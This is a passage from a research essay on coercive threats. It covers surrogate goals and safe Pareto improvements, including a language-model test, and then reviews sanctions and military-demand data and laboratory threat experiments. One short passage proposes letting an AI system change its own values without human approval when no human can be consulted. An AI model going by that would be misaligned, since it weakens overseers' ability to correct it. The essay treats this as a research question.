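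Alice also needs a reason to switch to the surrogate threat, so DiGiovanni suggests making it slightly less bad for her to carry out than the original. In the demand for money, 40% of targets refuse, and carrying out the real harm costs the coercer 20. Each target could treat the coercer destroying 19 of the coercer's own money as equally bad. The coercer would then threaten to do that instead, because it would save 1 whenever a target refused. The coercer would still carry out 40% of its threats, but expected harm to what the targets originally cared about would fall from 8 to zero.

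The coercer must believe that the target really cares about the surrogate goal. If the coercer isn't sure, the target can offer it a larger saving. For example, the target could respond to the destruction of 15 as strongly as to a harm that costs the coercer 20.

A human target would struggle to keep to such a policy, knowing that the surrogate threat was harmless. If they refused every surrogate threat, the coercer would go back to threatening the real harm. An AI agent might be easier to adapt. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with language models in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money.

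The researchers compared several methods. The simplest was to tell the model to adopt the surrogate goal. Another was to train it further on examples of the desired behaviour. A third used separate requests to the model. In the first, the model decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model translated the threat into an ordinary one in a second request. In the final request, which didn't mention surrogate goals, the model responded to the translated threat, so it couldn't be influenced by knowing that the original threat was harmless. They also tried this method with a model trained to translate threats.

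Training and separate requests both worked much better than simple instructions at making models respond the same way to the two kinds of threat. Separate requests also had the fewest side effects. When people in a scenario burned money for reasons unrelated to threats, separate requests changed the models' behaviour by at most 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for trained models.

These results come from an early test on models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models could only give in or refuse, and the researchers had to design their instructions to keep the models from always refusing or from giving in to pointless threats. Oesterheld and colleagues note that it is harder to find an equivalent surrogate threat if the original would affect a third party, or if the target could respond in other ways, such as running advertisements of its own. The tests also didn't examine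 whether a coercer would believe that the agent had a surrogate goal.

### Simulated conflict

Two sides can also keep their ordinary goals and agree to replace a real war with a simulated one. In DiGiovanni's description, they would bargain as before but accept the result of the simulation if they failed to settle. This would involve four steps:

1. Each side commits itself to accepting the simulated result, provided the other does too.
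2. They make and answer demands as if a real war would follow a failure to agree.
3. If they fail to agree, they simulate the war using the best available information about their strengths.
4. The loser gives up whatever it would have lost in a real defeat.

In Fearon's $100 example with even odds, a real war is worth $30 to each side on average, while a simulated war is worth $50 because it avoids the costs of fighting. If A has an 80% chance of winning, simulation raises A's average from $60 to $80 and B's from $0 to $20. Each side gets $20 more in both cases, and neither has to agree that the split is fair.

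DiGiovanni mentions single combat and counting coup as historical precedents, though he cautions that there are important differences. (Counting coup was a practice among Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.)

A replacement can itself be harmful, as long as it is less harmful than the original. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the influence. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They might agree that if their demands clash, both will try to seize control without using the device.

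Some versions need neither a simulation nor a representative. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) propose that the two sides first commit to real actions that depend on what they will write on pieces of paper, and then write down their choices. A court or an outside observer can check afterwards whether they kept their commitments. This way, nobody has to prove that a representative has adopted different goals, which seems impossible when the people in the dispute make the decisions themselves.

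*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, each loses 9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never normally concede, because swerving always gives it more.

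On paper, however, the players can use the concession. If one writes "dare" and the other writes "swerve", the second player concedes and they divide the 8, with 5 for the one who wrote "dare" and 3 for the other. If both write "swerve", each gets 4. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that they carry out the real clash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. In every case, each player's average payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before.

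In the equilibrium where each player dares one time in six, the agreement reduces real clashes from about 2.8% of encounters to 1.2%. Some clashes remain because writing "dare" still has to be risky. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that more games allow safe improvements if players can pay each other, destroy some of their own gains or make contracts with outsiders that depend on the result. In tests on randomly generated games, payments between players did especially well.

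### A limit on each side's losses

The countries in the desert example have to agree on their new instructions. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether agents would choose such improvements on their own. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program. The players don't have to be in equilibrium, so each may be wrong about what the other will submit.

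In one example, two people's AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. One time is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite, there is no meeting and both people get nothing.

A renegotiating program first works out what would happen if both sides kept to their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, they keep to their original plans. In the example, both assistants could still insist on their favourite times but agree to fall back on the third.

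To avoid a new dispute over the fallback, each program can list several acceptable outcomes and adjust its list in response to the other program. A rule then chooses from the outcomes that appear on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no player has a reason to avoid programs that together guarantee it at least as good a result as its worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In the meeting example, each person is guaranteed at least 1.

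A player can safely offer such a fallback because the other side gets no more from it than from conceding everything, and so doesn't gain by holding out for it. But the players may get only what the fallback guarantees. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players with certain beliefs would fail to agree on anything better.

In the running example, if the coercer demands 50 and nothing else is available, the worst efficient outcome for the target is to pay 50, and the worst for the coercer is to receive nothing. The guarantee would therefore reduce the target's loss after a refusal from 60 to at most 50, and the coercer would no longer lose 20. If the threatened harm were 6,000, the target would still lose at most 50. The guarantee helps most when a coercer backs a small demand with an enormous harm, and it offers little protection if the coercer demands almost everything the target has.

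The proof assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly and submit their programs at the same time. Each player must also be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The proof also assumes that a player includes a fallback if it would do equally well with or without one.

### Bolder demands

Agents may take more risks if failing to agree becomes less harmful. In the clash between demands for 60 and 40, the worst efficient outcome for each side is 40. Suppose the two sides agree that if both demand 60, each will get 40 instead of losing 50. They gain from this agreement if their demands don't change, but it also makes demanding 60 safe. A side that demands 60 gets 60 if the other demands 40, and if the other demands 60, it gets 40, which is no less than it would get by demanding 40. Both sides therefore always demand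 60 and get 40 each, less than the 49 they averaged when they chose at random without the agreement.

The agreement is safe only if it doesn't affect the original demands. DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might ensure this. Under participation independence, a side must make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it must make the demand it would make if it knew the other side would refuse to take part.

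The sides that always demand 60 can meet the first condition, since they demand 60 from both participants and non-participants. They fail the second, because without an agreement each would have demanded 60 only 10% of the time. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether the second condition is necessary, but in this example it determines whether the sides gain or lose from the agreement.

An agent may also worry that others, knowing it is willing to compromise, will refuse to take part and bargain harder. DiGiovanni answers that the agent can withhold the fallback from agents that do this. He acknowledges that one program in the 2024 model needs changing because it makes the offer unconditionally, so others could exploit it. It could also be harder to show that taking part is harmless if agents set their demands using rough information, such as whether the other side ever uses safe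 improvements.

### Disputes over which improvement to adopt

Two sides may both want to avoid a harm but disagree about what should replace it. If each demands 60 and the demands are incompatible, one side might propose a fallback that gives it 55 and the other 45, while the other proposes the reverse. If neither accepts the other's proposal, the harm goes ahead. The disagreement over the fallback recreates the original dispute, but with less at stake.

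The lists of acceptable results in the 2024 model solve only part of this problem. They can guarantee each side 40, but the remaining 20 may be lost because each side wants more of it. Surrogate goals and simulated conflict avoid some disputes because they leave the original demands in place. But the sides still have to agree on details, such as how much money the coercer should burn or what information to use in the simulation, and each may prefer those that favour it.

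### Harms that persuade because they are real

Replacing the harm is harder when conflict arises because one side doesn't know how much the other fears that harm. In Fearon's $100 example with private costs, A demands $60, B accepts three times out of four, and A averages $52.50.

If a simulated war replaced the real one, B could refuse at no cost and average $50 instead of the $40 A has offered. Every B would therefore refuse, and A would average only $50. A is better off with the threat of a real war, so it would reject the simulation.

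Both sides could gain if a harmless simulation replaced war and B still answered A's demand as though the war would be real. A would then average $57.50, and a B that refused would avoid the cost of war. But only B knows what a war would cost it, so A can't easily check whether B would have fought. The danger of war discourages a B with high costs from pretending to be tougher than it is, and the simulation removes that danger. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave extending their result to private information for future work.

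A simulation can also fail because it needs facts that one side wants to hide. An accurate simulation of the Russo-Japanese War would have needed Japan's secret plans and some way to keep Russia from learning them.

Deterrers sometimes carry out a threat to persuade other targets. A gang that burns one shop to frighten nineteen other owners might get the same result by burning its own money, if the owners took this as proof that it keeps its word. But they might conclude only that it is willing to lose money. Burning money also wouldn't replace destroying a weapon that an owner could use against the gang, because the gang benefits from the weapon's loss as well.

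### Missing the chance to avoid the harm

Agents might rule out a safe improvement before they recognise its value. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems would probably use such improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. An early system might make a crude commitment that leaves no room for renegotiation, or choose a strategy that gives others no reason to agree.

An agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has one cares about the surrogate threats its demands may provoke, so it has a reason to be cautious. If it chooses its demands first and expects to adopt a surrogate goal later, it may demand more because it doesn't yet care about those threats. Others would then have less reason to go along with the surrogate goal.

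Sensible precautions could also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could not adopt the goal. He suggests that the developers could allow an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human.

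## How often real coercers have carried out their threats

Replacing a threatened harm with something milder matters more if coercers often carry out their threats. To measure how often they do, researchers need a list of threats that includes those the target gave in to and those the coercer dropped. Such lists are rare, because a war or an embargo leaves more evidence than a demand that somebody quietly met. One of the fullest records covers economic sanctions.

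### What followed 625 sanctions threats

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*, describe 1,412 cases in which one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions to make another state change its policies. The threat can be an official's statement, a draft law, or an existing law that will bring in sanctions if the target behaves in a certain way. The sanctions range from tariffs and travel bans to blockades. States imposed sanctions in 845 of these cases, or 60%. This isn't an execution rate, because in some cases the researchers found no threat beforehand. (Version 4.0, the newest that Morgan, Bapat and colleagues list on the project's website, also ends in 2005.)

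Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, exclude sanctions without a recorded threat and cases that lack other key information. Of the 625 remaining threats, 134 (21.4%) led the target to give in at least partly before any sanctions began. States carried out 285 of the other 491, which is 58% of the threats that targets resisted and 45.6% of all threats.

Once sanctions had begun, 93 of the 285 targets gave in at least partly, so they suffered some of the harm and also made a concession, while the other 192 held out. In the remaining 206 cases, the target didn't give in and no sanctions followed. These threats weren't necessarily bluffs, because Morgan and Kobayashi's main analysis counts a negotiated settlement as a failed threat.

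The 45.6% rate counts a tariff on one product and a total embargo equally as threats carried out, and almost half of the 1,412 cases are purely about trade practices. Carrying out sanctions threats at this rate therefore implies much less suffering than carrying out threats of war at the same rate would.

### Military demands since 1918

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change, such as withdrawing troops or replacing a minister, and threatened to use force if it refused. The threat can be verbal or consist of public military manoeuvres that accompany the demand. Sechser leaves out threats between states already at war and threats against rebels or terrorists.

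The target complied fully with 87 of the 210 demands, or 41.4%. The other 58.6% failed to win full compliance, but that doesn't show how often challengers carried out their threats, because some targets met part of the demand and some challengers didn't follow through. In 1979, Iran rejected American demands to release the American embassy hostages, and the threat of force had faded by the time Iran freed them in 1981. But after Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, the United States and its allies drove the Iraqi army out. Sechser's data include whether the challenger used force in each case, but his article gives no total.

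| | Economic sanctions | Military demands |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Morgan and Kobayashi | Sechser |
| Period | 1945–2005 | 1918–2001 |
| Number of threats | 625 | 210 |
| What counts as a threat | A warning that sanctions are possible unless the target changes its behaviour | An explicit demand for a material change, backed by a threat of force |
| What counts as carrying it out | Any sanctions, from a tariff to a blockade | Any violent use of force by the challenger |
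| Target gave in | 21.4%, at least partly and before sanctions began | 41.4%, in full |
| Threat carried out | 45.6% | No total given |
| Carried out after the target resisted | 58% | No total given |

The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) finds that American efforts to coerce other states between 1991 and 2018 failed as often as they succeeded. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) reports a 30% success rate for nuclear compellence, which means using nuclear weapons to make another state change what it is doing.

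Deterrent threats may work somewhat more often than compellent ones. Sechser cites two studies of threats made to protect another state, which found success rates of about 59% and 50%. But he warns that states may make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances, so the comparison is tentative. It is also hard to know whether a deterrent threat worked, because the target may never have planned to attack.

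### Hostages, pirates, separatists and strikes

Nearly every ransom demand implies that the hostage will suffer if nobody pays. The economist Anja Shortland, who has studied the ransom business, finds that most hostages come home once somebody pays. A kidnapper who kills a hostage has nothing left to sell. The number of deaths isn't a reliable measure of how often kidnappers carry out their threats, because some hostages die of illness or during rescue attempts, while kidnappers injure others to speed up payment and then release them.

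Pirates in the early eighteenth century relied on frightening future victims. The economist Peter Leeson argues that they usually spared crews that surrendered and killed those that resisted. They also tortured captives who hid or destroyed valuables, so that other crews would hear about it and hand everything over. According to one account from the time, the pirate Edward Low mutilated a Portuguese captain who had dropped his gold into the sea. Such accounts make the threat clear, but they can't establish how often pirates carried it out, because writers had less to report when a crew surrendered quietly.

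Governments that face separatists may have an audience too. The political scientist Barbara Walter found that a government is less likely to make concessions to one separatist group if its country contains more groups that might make similar demands later. The reputation models predict this pattern. But refusing a concession doesn't always mean going to war, so the share of governments that refuse doesn't measure how often governments carry out their threats either.

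In a strike, workers lose wages and the firm loses output, so both would gain by agreeing at once to the contract they eventually sign. Most contract negotiations end without a strike. The economists John Kennan and Robert Wilson examined whether private information could explain why the others don't. In one type of model, the union doesn't know how profitable the firm is. A profitable firm agrees to high wages to avoid a strike, while an unprofitable one endures a strike to prove that it can't afford them. Longer strikes should therefore end in lower wages, but the evidence for this is mixed.

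Strikes also differ from most other threats because the workers can stop at any time. An army can't undo an invasion, and a kidnapper can't bring a dead hostage back to life. A union can therefore carry out its threat more readily than a coercer whose harm is irreversible.

### Threats that nobody counts

The execution rate a researcher finds depends on which threats are counted. Suppose 100 states would like to do something that a powerful neighbour is known to punish. Seventy of them never try. The neighbour warns the other 30. Ten back down and 20 go ahead, and the neighbour punishes 12 of those 20. A researcher who counts only explicit warnings finds an execution rate of 40%. If the 70 states that never tried also count as targets, the rate is 12%.

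This problem arises in the sanctions data when a law threatens every state in the world. American law, for example, provides for sanctions against states that sponsor terrorism or explode nuclear devices. Suppose such a law applies to 150 states, three of them break it, and the United States punishes all three. The execution rate is 2% if every state counts as a target but 100% if only the offenders do. Morgan and colleagues record a case only when a state breaks the law. They reason that most states would have complied anyway, so counting all of them would make threats look far too effective. Their rule makes sense for measuring how often threats succeed, but it raises the execution rate.

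Sechser points out that lists of international crises leave out disputes that never came close to fighting, so they may miss threats that the target obeyed at once. The lists also include many events without any demand, such as North Korea's surprise invasion of South Korea in 1950. Only 117 of the 435 crises in one widely used list correspond to demands in his data.

Coercers also hold back threats they expect to fail. *Standoffs*, a study of nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, finds that leaders often pass up chances to use their arsenals as leverage, even when this might mean political defeat. If these leaders had made threats, some targets would probably have refused. The record therefore can't show how often a coercer would have to punish if it threatened everyone it wanted to influence.

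Some harms that look like carried-out threats serve another purpose. Sechser includes threats that may not have been sincere, because the target often couldn't tell at the time whether they were. Austria made harsh demands of Serbia in July 1914, hoping Serbia would refuse and give it an excuse for war. Some people think the United States would have invaded Iraq in 2003 whatever Iraq did. In cases like these, war follows a refusal, but complying might not have prevented it.

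The same is true of some sanctions. One aim recorded in the sanctions data is to deny the target strategic materials, which an export ban does whether or not the target changes its policy. Slantchev notes a similar problem with troop movements, since an army preparing to attack can look much like one meant only to frighten.

The rate also depends on how researchers count the threats in a dispute. Britain and France repeatedly threatened Germany over reparations after the First World War, and Sechser counts each new threat as a separate case. But he counts Japan's many demands on China in 1936 as one case, because Japan backed them all with a single threat. If a coercer makes four threats in a dispute and attacks only after the last, the rate is 25% when each threat is a case and 100% when the whole dispute is one case.

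A single campaign can have a large effect on the totals. Of the 186 sanctions cases between 2000 and 2005 that weren't about trade, 71 arose from American efforts to make other states exempt Americans from prosecution by the International Criminal Court.

### A model that fits the totals

Morgan and Kobayashi used their data to test a model that Morgan had developed with Anne Miers in 1999. In this model, sanctions happen because only the target knows whether it is weak and would give in after a short period of sanctions, or tough and would endure them indefinitely. The target first chooses whether to resist the threat. If it resists, the sender (the state making the threat) chooses whether to impose sanctions.

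Suppose that half of all targets are weak and that winning the dispute is worth 100 to the sender. Sanctions cost the sender 20 if the target soon gives in and 40 if the target never does. Compared with giving in at once, a weak target that resists gains 60 if the sender backs down but loses 40 if the sender imposes sanctions.

If weak targets always gave in, only tough targets would resist, so the sender would back down when a target resisted. But then weak targets would have a reason to resist. In equilibrium, half of the weak targets resist, so one in three of the targets that resist is weak. The sender imposes sanctions on 60% of those that resist. Sanctions gain it 80 one time in three and lose it 40 the other two times, so on average it does as well by imposing them as by backing down. A weak target also does equally well on average whether it resists or gives in.

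With the assumed payoffs, 25 out of 100 threats succeed at once and 45 lead to sanctions, 15 of which eventually work. These results are close to Morgan and Kobayashi's data, in which 21.4% of threats succeeded before sanctions, 45.6% led to sanctions, and about a third of those sanctions worked. But the match proves little, because different payoffs would have given different results.

A better test is whether the rates change as the model predicts. Suppose a short period of sanctions cost a weak target 90 instead of 40. A smaller risk of sanctions would then deter it from resisting, so the sender would impose them only 40% of the time. In practice, the rate rises with the expected cost. For issues that weren't especially important to the target, Morgan and Kobayashi's estimates imply that senders carried out about 66% of resisted threats when the expected cost to the target was major or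 severe, and about 55% when it was minor.

The model also predicts that threats work better when the issue matters more to the sender. Morgan and Kobayashi assume that senders care most about security issues. But when sanctions would have cost the sender little, their estimates imply that about 11% of threats over security issues succeeded, compared with about 23% of other threats.

This second result is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. The security issues are military action, territorial disputes and the supply of weapons to others. Morgan and Kobayashi also classify all three as especially important to the target. Threats over these issues may have failed because the target cared more about them than about other issues, even if the sender did too.

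The data gave some support to one prediction, that threats would succeed less often when sanctions would be expensive for the sender, but this result was no longer statistically significant after Morgan and Kobayashi controlled for other differences between cases. The data still did not support the model when they excluded trade disputes, counted negotiated settlements as successes, or allowed for the fact that states choose whom to threaten. They conclude that senders and targets seem to pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory requires, and suggest studying sanctions as a form of law enforcement instead.

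The model's assumption that a target can avoid most of the damage by giving in early may also be wrong. Suppose a policy is worth 30 to the target, and sanctions would do it 40 in damage, 36 of it at the start. The target would abandon the policy if it were sure that sanctions would otherwise follow. But once they had begun, giving in would prevent only 4 of the damage, so the target would keep the policy. A threat can therefore be strong enough to make the target comply even though carrying it out would achieve nothing.

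### New leaders, empty threats and strong challengers

Other evidence fits the private-information explanation better. According to PoliSciData, a website that summarizes political science research, one study of the sanctions data found that states were more likely to carry out a threat when the target had a newer leader, and the pattern was stronger in autocracies. Outsiders know less about how firmly a new leader controls the country, so they are more likely to misjudge what the leader will accept. That control may be especially hard to judge in an autocracy.

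Military crises may follow a similar pattern. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) report some indication that crises are most likely to escalate in their early stages, because the two sides often don't yet know each other's red lines or how the other will interpret their actions. If so, some of the danger comes from ignorance, which gradually lessens as the two sides learn about each other during the crisis.

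The reputation explanation also has some support. Peterson's *Sending a Message* examines how targets respond to what the United States did after earlier sanctions threats. Research on this question, as summarized by PoliSciData, found strong evidence that targets are less likely to give in if the United States has recently backed down from a threat, and weaker evidence that they are more likely to give in if it has recently imposed sanctions on another state that resisted.

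But the effect may not extend to military threats. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to list the verbal threats and military mobilizations that American presidents have used to compel other states since 1970. Its results cast doubt on theories of reputation and on some theories of costly signals. The two sets of findings may differ because a state loses less by imposing sanctions than by going to war, so it can more easily impose them for the sake of its reputation.

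Sechser found that challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target got full compliance 36% of the time, while those that spent less got it 60% of the time. States with nuclear weapons succeeded in only six of 33 demands on states without them. This pattern might reflect a commitment problem. Sechser has argued that a target has more reason to worry about its reputation when the challenger is powerful, because if the target gives in, the challenger may return with another demand that its power makes harder to resist.

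Another possibility is that strong states take more risks. In Fearon's model of private costs, a state that would lose little from war makes larger demands and accepts a greater chance of refusal. Weak states would threaten stronger ones only when they were fairly sure of success. They would then succeed more often because they chose their targets carefully. More than one of these explanations could be true, and Sechser's simple comparisons can't separate them.

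He also found that threats succeeded half the time when the challenger mobilized troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, but only 12.5% of the time when it did neither. This fits the idea that costly preparations make a threat believable. But states may instead mobilize when they care most about the issue, in which case the target might have believed them anyway.

These records provide little evidence about mistaken punishment. The sanctions data have no category for a target that complied but suffered sanctions anyway. Criminal groups may better show how serious the problem is. Leeson and Rogers, in *Organizing Crime*, point out that a criminal cartel can't undo a killing if it later finds that the victim hadn't cheated. Mistakes are more common when every member may punish suspected cheats, and each one can provoke retaliation.

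Suppose a cartel has ten members, and each would wrongly suspect any given colleague 1% of the time. If they judge independently and any member may punish on suspicion, an innocent member has almost a 9% chance of being punished. If only the boss may punish, the chance is 1%. Leeson and Rogers argue that this helps explain why the Sicilian Mafia has a hierarchy, although the boss may abuse this power.

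### Error, anger and leaders who escape the costs

Real people may have fought for other reasons even in cases where rational agents might have fought. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld observe that decision-makers' stress rises sharply during a crisis and affects their decisions. Stress could lead to the same early escalation as uncertainty about red lines. Morgan and Kobayashi's results also raise the possibility that states don't respond to each other's incentives as carefully as the models assume.

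Sechser lists several reasons why making a state change course seems harder than deterring it. A target may fear that giving in will invite further demands, or doubt the threat of a challenger that has to take the first step toward war. Rational agents could have both concerns. A target may also feel humiliated, or dislike losing something more than it would enjoy gaining it, but rational agents need not share those reactions.

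Leaders can also benefit from a war that harms their country, as in Powell's account of a ruling faction that needs a victory. *Ballots and Blackmail* finds in data on military demands that pairs of democracies are less likely to threaten each other than other pairs of states are. This may be because voters punish leaders for damaging disputes, but the study considers several other explanations. Having to answer to voters doesn't seem to make a leader's threats more effective. In Sechser's data, democracies got full compliance 40% of the time and other states 42%.

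The political scientist Erik Gartzke has argued that rationalist theory implies that nobody can reliably predict which disputes will lead to war. If both sides can see that one of them is stronger, they take this into account when they bargain. War results from what they don't know about each other, and outside researchers usually don't know it either.

In Fearon's $100 example, when each side has an even chance of winning, A demands $60 and B fights a quarter of the time. If A's chance of winning rises to 60%, its best demand rises to $70, and B still fights a quarter of the time. A researcher who knew only the balance of power would find that it didn't affect the risk of war, even though it had a large effect on the terms of peace.

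Gartzke's argument makes it harder to tell rational wars from blunders. A war may begin because B stood to lose unusually little by fighting or because a leader lost his temper, and either looks like chance to an outsider. So even if the causes of war are hard to predict, that doesn't show that the people who fought were rational.

The economist Christopher Blattman stresses that most rivals don't fight. The hundreds of street gangs he has studied in Medellín usually negotiate instead of going to war. Countries often hold back too. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, and the two countries stayed at peace, even though they had fought several wars before. People who study only wars miss such cases and may conclude that ordinary hostility or a single provocation is enough to start one.

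Blattman attributes wars to five causes. Two of them, uncertainty and commitment problems, also appear in Fearon's account. The others are leaders who don't suffer the harms of war, goals such as glory or revenge, and mistaken beliefs about oneself or one's enemies. His evidence supports the claim that rivals usually move toward a settlement because fighting would harm them both. But it doesn't show how often coercers carry out their threats, because two rivals can live in peace without either having threatened the other.

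### What better reasoning would leave in place

Agents that reasoned better would be less likely to punish someone in anger, misjudge their own strength or panic during a crisis. But a ruler who gains from a war while others suffer the harm isn't making a mistake, so a cleverer ruler might start the same war. Similarly, a cleverer kidnapper might still kill one hostage to frighten other families into paying ransom.

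In the sanctions model, the execution rate could depend heavily on which abilities improve. If senders could tell weak targets from tough ones before making a threat, they would have no reason to threaten the tough ones. Weak targets would know that the sender meant to carry out the threat, so they would give in at once, and the execution rate would fall from 45% to zero.

Suppose instead that senders still couldn't tell the targets apart, but could bind themselves to punish anyone who resisted. They would want to do so, because it would raise their average gain from 25 to 30. Every weak target would then give in and every tough one would resist, so the execution rate would rise from 45% to 50%. The sanctions would also last longer, because all 50 sanctioned targets would endure them indefinitely. Without binding commitments, 15 of the 45 sanctioned targets soon give in.

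## What experiments show about when threats are carried out

Researchers can rarely separate the causes of conflict using records of real coercion, because a state that carries out a threat may be misinformed, worried about its reputation and angry all at once. In a laboratory, they can set the payoff for each choice, change only one feature of the game and compare what people do with a model's predictions.

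### Changing one cause at a time

Quek (2017), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, designed bargaining games to separate the effects of private information and commitment problems. Conflict became much more common when the players faced a commitment problem. But when power was about to shift from one player to the other, private information made no significant difference to how often they fought. The coming shift may already have given one side such a strong reason to attack that private information added little, so this result doesn't show that private information is harmless. The experiment by Abbink and colleagues also supports the commitment explanation, since players fought less when the rising side could bind itself.

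In *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991) studied private information without a shift in power. Two players divided a sum whose size only one of them knew. Suppose the sum is equally likely to be 100 or 40, and the uninformed player can dictate terms. Demanding nearly 100 would cause a strike whenever the sum was 40, but it would still yield almost 50 on average, more than a safe demand of just under 40. If the smaller sum were 60, a safe demand of just under 60 would yield more, and the player would have no reason to risk a strike. Forsythe and colleagues found more strikes in the games where this kind of reasoning predicted them, although the theory didn't account for every strike.

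Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested the role of reputation in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* by having people play the chain-store game. Stores did fight rivals at a loss to keep later ones out, and the behaviour of experienced players matched several of the model's predictions. Experience therefore doesn't necessarily make people more peaceful, since they may learn that fighting is profitable.

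In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) varied the number of rivals a defender would face. Defenders generally built reputations for fighting and benefited from doing so, but some didn't respond to the number of rivals as the model predicted. Tingley and Walter suggest that people differ in their preferences and reasoning ability. Better reasoners would make fewer mistakes about when a reputation is worth having, but they could still differ in how much they liked to fight.

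In a companion experiment on cheap talk, Tingley and Walter let defenders send free, non-binding threats. The threats deterred some rivals early on, and defenders who made them became more eager to fight. Neither result should occur if everyone cares only about money and knows that everyone else does too.

### A threat to leave both players with nothing

Economists have also studied demands for money in experiments, as Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter (2011) did in *Extortion in the laboratory*. In a later deterrence experiment, reported in the preliminary draft *Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019) counted the threats that targets obeyed and those that coercers carried out. The 294 participants played a game about dividing $20. Each person kept the same role for 20 rounds, but the pairs changed.

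In one version, the first mover can either share, which gives them $7 and the second mover $13, or grab, which gives them $17 and the second mover $3. After a grab, the second mover can accept the $3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing. The theory predicts that a second mover who cares only about money will never punish, even after threatening to, so the first mover will always grab.

In half the sessions, second movers could send a message first. The table covers five versions of the game that differ in how much the second mover loses by punishing. The second column gives Ellsberg's critical risk, the chance of punishment above which a first mover who wants money should share.

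| Cost of punishing | Critical risk | Grabs punished, without messages | Grabs punished, with messages | First movers who shared, without messages | First movers who shared, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 53% | 65% | 50% | 68% | 85% |
| $2 | 56% | 48% | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| $3 | 59% | 38% | 31% | 35% | 63% |
| $4 | 63% | 23% | 24% | 14% | 35% |
| $5 | 67% | 8% | 20% | 8% | 25% |

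People punished far more than the theory predicts, but they punished less when it cost more. Without messages, they punished about two-thirds of grabs when it cost them $1 and one in twelve when it cost $5. First movers seem to have anticipated this, since they shared most often when punishment was cheap.

When second movers could send messages, which let them threaten punishment, first movers shared more in every version. Second movers still punished about 30% of grabs, the same rate as without messages. Because there were fewer grabs to punish, the share of games that ended in punishment fell from about 18% to 13%. Each punishment destroyed $20, so the players together earned $1.05 more per game. The gain went to the second movers, while the first movers earned less than they did without messages.

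### How many threats people carried out

Just over half of the messages contained a threat to punish. Dufwenberg and colleagues also ran a version in which the first mover had to grab twice, and the second mover could send a message only after the first grab. Across both versions, second movers made 709 threats. First movers obeyed 433 (61%) and defied 276. Second movers carried out 119 of the threats that were defied, which is 43% of those threats and 17% of all threats.

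The experiment's results therefore fall between the two simplest theoretical cases. A coercer who cares only about money and isn't bound by their threats would have carried out none of the defied threats, and a bound coercer would have carried out all of them. Second movers who stated a threat were partly committed to it. In the version with one chance to grab, they punished 43% of grabs, compared with 18% for those who had sent some other message.

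Much of the deterrence came from bluffing. In the same version, first movers' average estimate of the chance of punishment was 41% without messages and 60% with them. Second movers' own estimates of how likely they were to punish rose only from 38% to 45%. For a first mover who wanted money, a 60% chance of punishment was just about enough to make sharing worthwhile, but a 45% chance was not.

If first movers had been more rational, more of them might have discounted the threats and grabbed. Whether that led to more punishment would depend on how second movers adapted. If coercers carried out the same share of defied threats, but targets obeyed only 40% of threats instead of 61%, the execution rate would rise from 17% to about 26%. Better reasoning by one side alone can therefore increase the harm, because targets who defy more threats will defy real ones as well as bluffs.

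Other experiments have found less willingness to follow through. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe one by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which participants made nine threats. Threateners had the chance to carry out five of these but carried out only one. That is too few cases to estimate a rate, but it is a reason not to assume that the 43% rate holds generally. In an ultimatum experiment by Croson and colleagues, people who threatened to reject low offers received better offers and were also more likely than others to reject the low offers they did get.

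### Anger as a way of being bound

To explain why words might bind the person who says them, Dufwenberg and colleagues use a model in which people become angry when they get less than they expected. The second mover's satisfaction is

own money - θ × frustration × the other player's money,

where θ measures how prone the person is to anger, and frustration is the gap between what they expected at the start and the best they can still get.

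In the version where punishing costs $3, suppose the second mover was sure that the first mover would share, but the first mover grabs instead. The second mover expected $13 and can now get at most $3, so their frustration is 10. Accepting gives them a utility of 3 - 170θ, where θ is their tendency to anger and 170 is their frustration multiplied by the $17 the other player keeps. Punishing gives them zero, so they punish if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. Even a slight tendency to anger is enough. A second mover who expected the grab feels no frustration and takes the $3, however prone to anger they are.

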